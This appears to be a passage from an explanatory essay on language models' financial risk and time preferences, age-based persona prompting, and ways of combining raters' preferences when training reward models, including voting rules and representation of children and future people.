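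Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied investments instead. They gave twelve models pairs of portfolios, each with an average return μ and a standard deviation σ (both in per cent), and estimated the number β in

value = μ − β(σ² + μ²).

A larger β means more aversion to risk. Every model had a positive β, but the largest was nearly four times the smallest. By these estimates, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B would choose a portfolio with an average return of 12% and a standard deviation of 35% over one with 6% and 10%, while Mistral's Ministral 3 would choose the safer one. The strength of a model's preferences also changed when the researchers reordered the options or added a third that was clearly worse.

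Buchanan and Foster also changed the risk attitude of Llama 3.1 by training it towards two chosen values of β, and its later choices matched those targets closely. A developer could in principle give a model the average risk attitude of retired people, new parents or the developer's own executives, and users might not notice.

In money tasks, some models look much more patient than people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found that small Qwen models discounted delayed money three to eight times less steeply than people did. By the formula psychologists usually apply to such answers, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 now to the average person in the comparison group, and $88 to $95 to the models.

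That patience may not be a real preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered one of these models $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline of one to five years. Only the $20,000 would arrive in time, but the model chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on which option was listed first. The strongest of the 30 models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got at least 95% of these questions right. A model also has no living expenses, so a preference for later money may just repeat standard financial advice.

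### Answering as an older person or a parent

Developers could try to represent people of different ages by telling a model to imitate someone of a given age. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, gave three older AI models a stockbroker's questionnaire 100 times for each of four ages. The table shows the average risk score, with higher scores meaning more willingness to take risks.

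| Age given to the model | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20s | 29.9 | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| 30s | 27.0 | 24.0 | 20.3 |
| 40s | 23.3 | 22.0 | 21.0 |
| 50s | 19.9 | 21.1 | 15.2 |

The direction of the age effect agrees with the Dutch and German panels, in which financial risk taking falls with age. Its size varies widely, from 3 points for Gemini to 10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 11 when Cho and colleagues told it to be risk-averse and 39 when they told it to be risk-seeking, so a thirty-year age difference moved its score by more than a third of that 28-point gap. The score also includes questions about investing knowledge and what the person already owns, so it doesn't measure risk attitude alone. The models also generally gave shorter investment horizons at older ages, but that could reflect approaching retirement, and real people's patience hardly varies with age.

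*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) found that the age and gender given to a model didn't noticeably change its risk preferences when it accepted or refused gambles, and treated this as a failure to reproduce human behaviour. But age has almost no correlation with people's choices in such tasks either, so the models may have been closer to people than the paper suggests. Other tests found real failures. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), two OpenAI models that imitated survey respondents were generally more risk-averse than the respondents. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models chose later rewards when prompted to think about the future, but only partly adapted their choices to the identity they were given.

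A model that matches a group's average values may still be wrong about most of its members. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports that adding a person's demographic profile brought five of seven models closer to the average values of that person's group. The drawback is that this stereotypes people, so a 65-year-old who enjoys risk would get advice that suits a typical 65-year-old.

Parenthood would be a harder test than age, and Cho and colleagues didn't include it. Its effects on people's risk attitudes are small and mixed, but many of the texts that models learn from portray parents as cautious and far-sighted. Researchers could test this well by asking a model to rate its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, first as a childless woman of 30 and then as the same woman with a baby. A fall of about half a point would match the German panel, while a fall of three points would suggest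 that the model was repeating the stereotype.

### Other ways to combine raters' preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, so that developers can see where raters disagree and avoid answers that some raters would score very badly. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Judging answers by the bottom of the range cut this to 13% for the best of the new models, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. In the launch example, if such a model recovered the raters' true values, this method would favour the short pause, which nobody values below 0.8. But the range covers only disagreement among raters, so it leaves out children and people not yet born.

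Developers could also fit a separate reward model for each group and then combine them, for instance by choosing the answer that leaves the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. This protects a minority if the groups differ sharply. Grouping raters by age or parenthood might achieve little, because each group would probably include both people who want a fast launch and people who want a pause, and its reward model would merge their preferences by the same Borda count. Grouping raters by the choices they make would work better. Children could have their own reward model if developers let them rate answers, and a 12-year-old can say which of two replies is better. Future people can't compare answers, so someone would have to invent their comparisons.

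Personal models, which *PRISM-X* tests, adapt to each user instead of merging everyone's preferences. This suits advice about savings, where a cautious father and his bold sister can follow different plans, but it doesn't help people choose a launch date for an AI system, because the same date applies to everyone.

Another approach, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces some of the human raters with a model that compares answers using a list of written principles. The public can help write the list. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose principles and vote on them, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. Principles can also cover people who will never be raters. A rule such as "give weight to the interests of later generations" would apply to every answer, and nobody would have to guess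 how a person in 2150 would vote. However, living adults would still decide whether to adopt the rule, and the rule would leave the amount of weight to the model.

Developers could also choose a voting rule openly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that every method of training on preferences implies a collective decision rule, so publishing the rule would only reveal a choice that developers make anyway. Ordinary voting rules don't transfer perfectly, because they are designed for a few fixed candidates and a chatbot can write an almost unlimited number of answers.

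An open rule could reserve some votes for representatives of children or future people. In the launch example, if these representatives had 10% of the votes and ranked the fast launch last, it would lose under the Borda count, and whichever pause they ranked first would win. The instructions given to the representatives would therefore matter as much as the rule.

A developer might instead use a model to simulate the missing people. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior* (2025) describes a simulated 7-year-old who asked for coffee when tired, and simulated elderly people who behaved much like the middle-aged. Researchers could notice these mistakes because they know what children and old people are like, but they can't check a simulated person from 2150 in the same way.
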